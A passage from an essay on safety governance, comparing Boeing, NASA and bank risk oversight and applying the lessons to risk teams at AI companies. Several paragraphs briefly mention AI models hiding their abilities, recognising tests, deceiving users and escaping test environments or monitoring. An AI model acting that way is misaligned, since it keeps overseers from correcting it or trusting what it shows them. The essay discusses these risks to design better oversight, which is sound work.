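In August and September 2019, Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee, and engineers throughout the company began reporting to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. A new product safety office reported to both the chief engineer and the board committee. Engineers could keep working on the same aircraft while decisions about their careers moved to the chief engineer's organization. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the crashes, noting that the board had previously had no committee responsible for aircraft safety.

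In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported partial improvement at Boeing. The company's changes had left managers with fewer chances to interfere with the FAA's representatives, but it could still retaliate against those representatives through their pay and their ranking for furloughs. The panel also found that employees described the safety culture less favourably than senior managers did. Boeing's written procedures for managing safety were complicated and changed so often that they confused staff.

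By then the company had had another serious failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The 2019 reforms had concentrated on design engineers, while this failure came from the factory floor. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million. Part of the reason was its allegation that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the agency's representatives to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule.

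Boeing had changed the organisation chart six years before that. The complaint was still about a deadline.

### Features that recur

The same design features come up in all this evidence, though none has proved sufficient alone.

| Feature | Evidence in its favour | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budget | Columbia's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money | NASA's headquarters was also under pressure to keep to a schedule |
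| Direct access to the board | Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis | There were only seven such banks, and Boeing's board committee did not prevent the 2024 failure |
| Information rights | The FAA never received a crucial simulator result | Boeing employees who had the result did not act on it |
| Protected careers | Banks with senior, well-paid risk officers had lower tail risk | Senior risk officers may come to share the traders' aims |
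| Outside regulator | Risk rose at large banks after Congress relaxed their oversight | The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees |

AI companies should be able to adopt a separate budget fairly easily, provided it includes compute. Its size is harder to set. NASA could estimate the cost of inspecting a heat shield, but nobody knows how much research it will take to make a far more capable model safe. A company could set a minimum and have someone outside product development review it each year. Even then, the money would help testers more than it would help alignment researchers. Testers mainly need to be free to report bad results, while alignment researchers also need the model builders' code and cooperation, which they can't buy.

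Access to the board is more useful when a risk team has something definite to report. A bank's risk officer can tell directors how much the bank would lose if house prices fell by a fifth, and they can compare that with its capital. The engineers who worried about the shuttle Columbia had no such number, and they had to prove that it was in danger when managers should have had to show that it was safe. An AI researcher who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities would also have no number to report and would have to prove the danger.

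Reversing the burden of proof is harder for AI than for a shuttle. Without methods that give strong guarantees, strictly requiring proof of safety could block every launch of a highly capable model. Some people would welcome that, but a company under commercial pressure would probably start accepting weak proof. A more modest rule would require the model's builders to answer a written objection before launch, and require anyone who overruled the objection to sign the record, as Griffin in effect did in 2006.

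AI companies can examine their systems more easily than NASA could examine Columbia's damaged wing in orbit. A developer can keep full logs of what a model did and give its risk team a copy to test for weeks. But because a model may recognise a test, risk staff also need records of its training and ordinary use.

Protecting the careers of people who assess risk is more complicated when they also do research. An engineer who represents the FAA checks other people's designs, but an alignment researcher may have invented the technique under review. That researcher would still be judging their own work even if another department reviewed their pay. The company could ask someone else to judge the technique, but very few people are qualified, and many of them work for competitors.

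Ellul and Yerramilli treated high pay as a sign of a risk officer's power, but left shares and options out of their comparison. At a frontier developer, shares and options may be the largest part of a senior employee's pay. A large shareholding would give a risk chief much the same incentive as a bonus for launching products. Paying them in cash, or in shares they can't cash in for many years, would weaken that incentive without making the job look junior.

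An outside regulator can compensate for weak independence inside a company only if it knows enough to challenge the company's technical judgments. The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because Boeing had the specialists, even though aviation engineering was a century old. Under aviation rules, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can test components and combine their failure rates to estimate whether a design meets that standard. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how often an AI model will deceive its users, so a company required to give a regulator a number would probably have to make one up.

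Regulators can still check matters that need less technical knowledge, such as whether a manager pressured a tester. The FAA's 2025 complaint about the delivery schedule is one example. Such checks would do little to reveal a danger nobody had thought of.

Rules could also create more paperwork. The bank risk committee chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed seemed to challenge management, but they spent about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, and the tasks that rules required left less time for monitoring. A bank can eventually tell from its bad loans whether this work was useful. An AI risk team may have no comparable result for years, so its managers could judge it by the number of reports it finishes.

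Because crashes are rare, aviation also learns from near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, where pilots, controllers and others can report things that nearly went wrong. NASA removes their names and shares the lessons across the industry. AI developers could do the same with escapes from test environments and failures of monitoring. They would have to agree on what counts as a near miss, and a company might hesitate to reveal one that exposed a weakness in its security. But such reports would let risk teams learn from problems before an accident and compare their company's problems with those of other developers.
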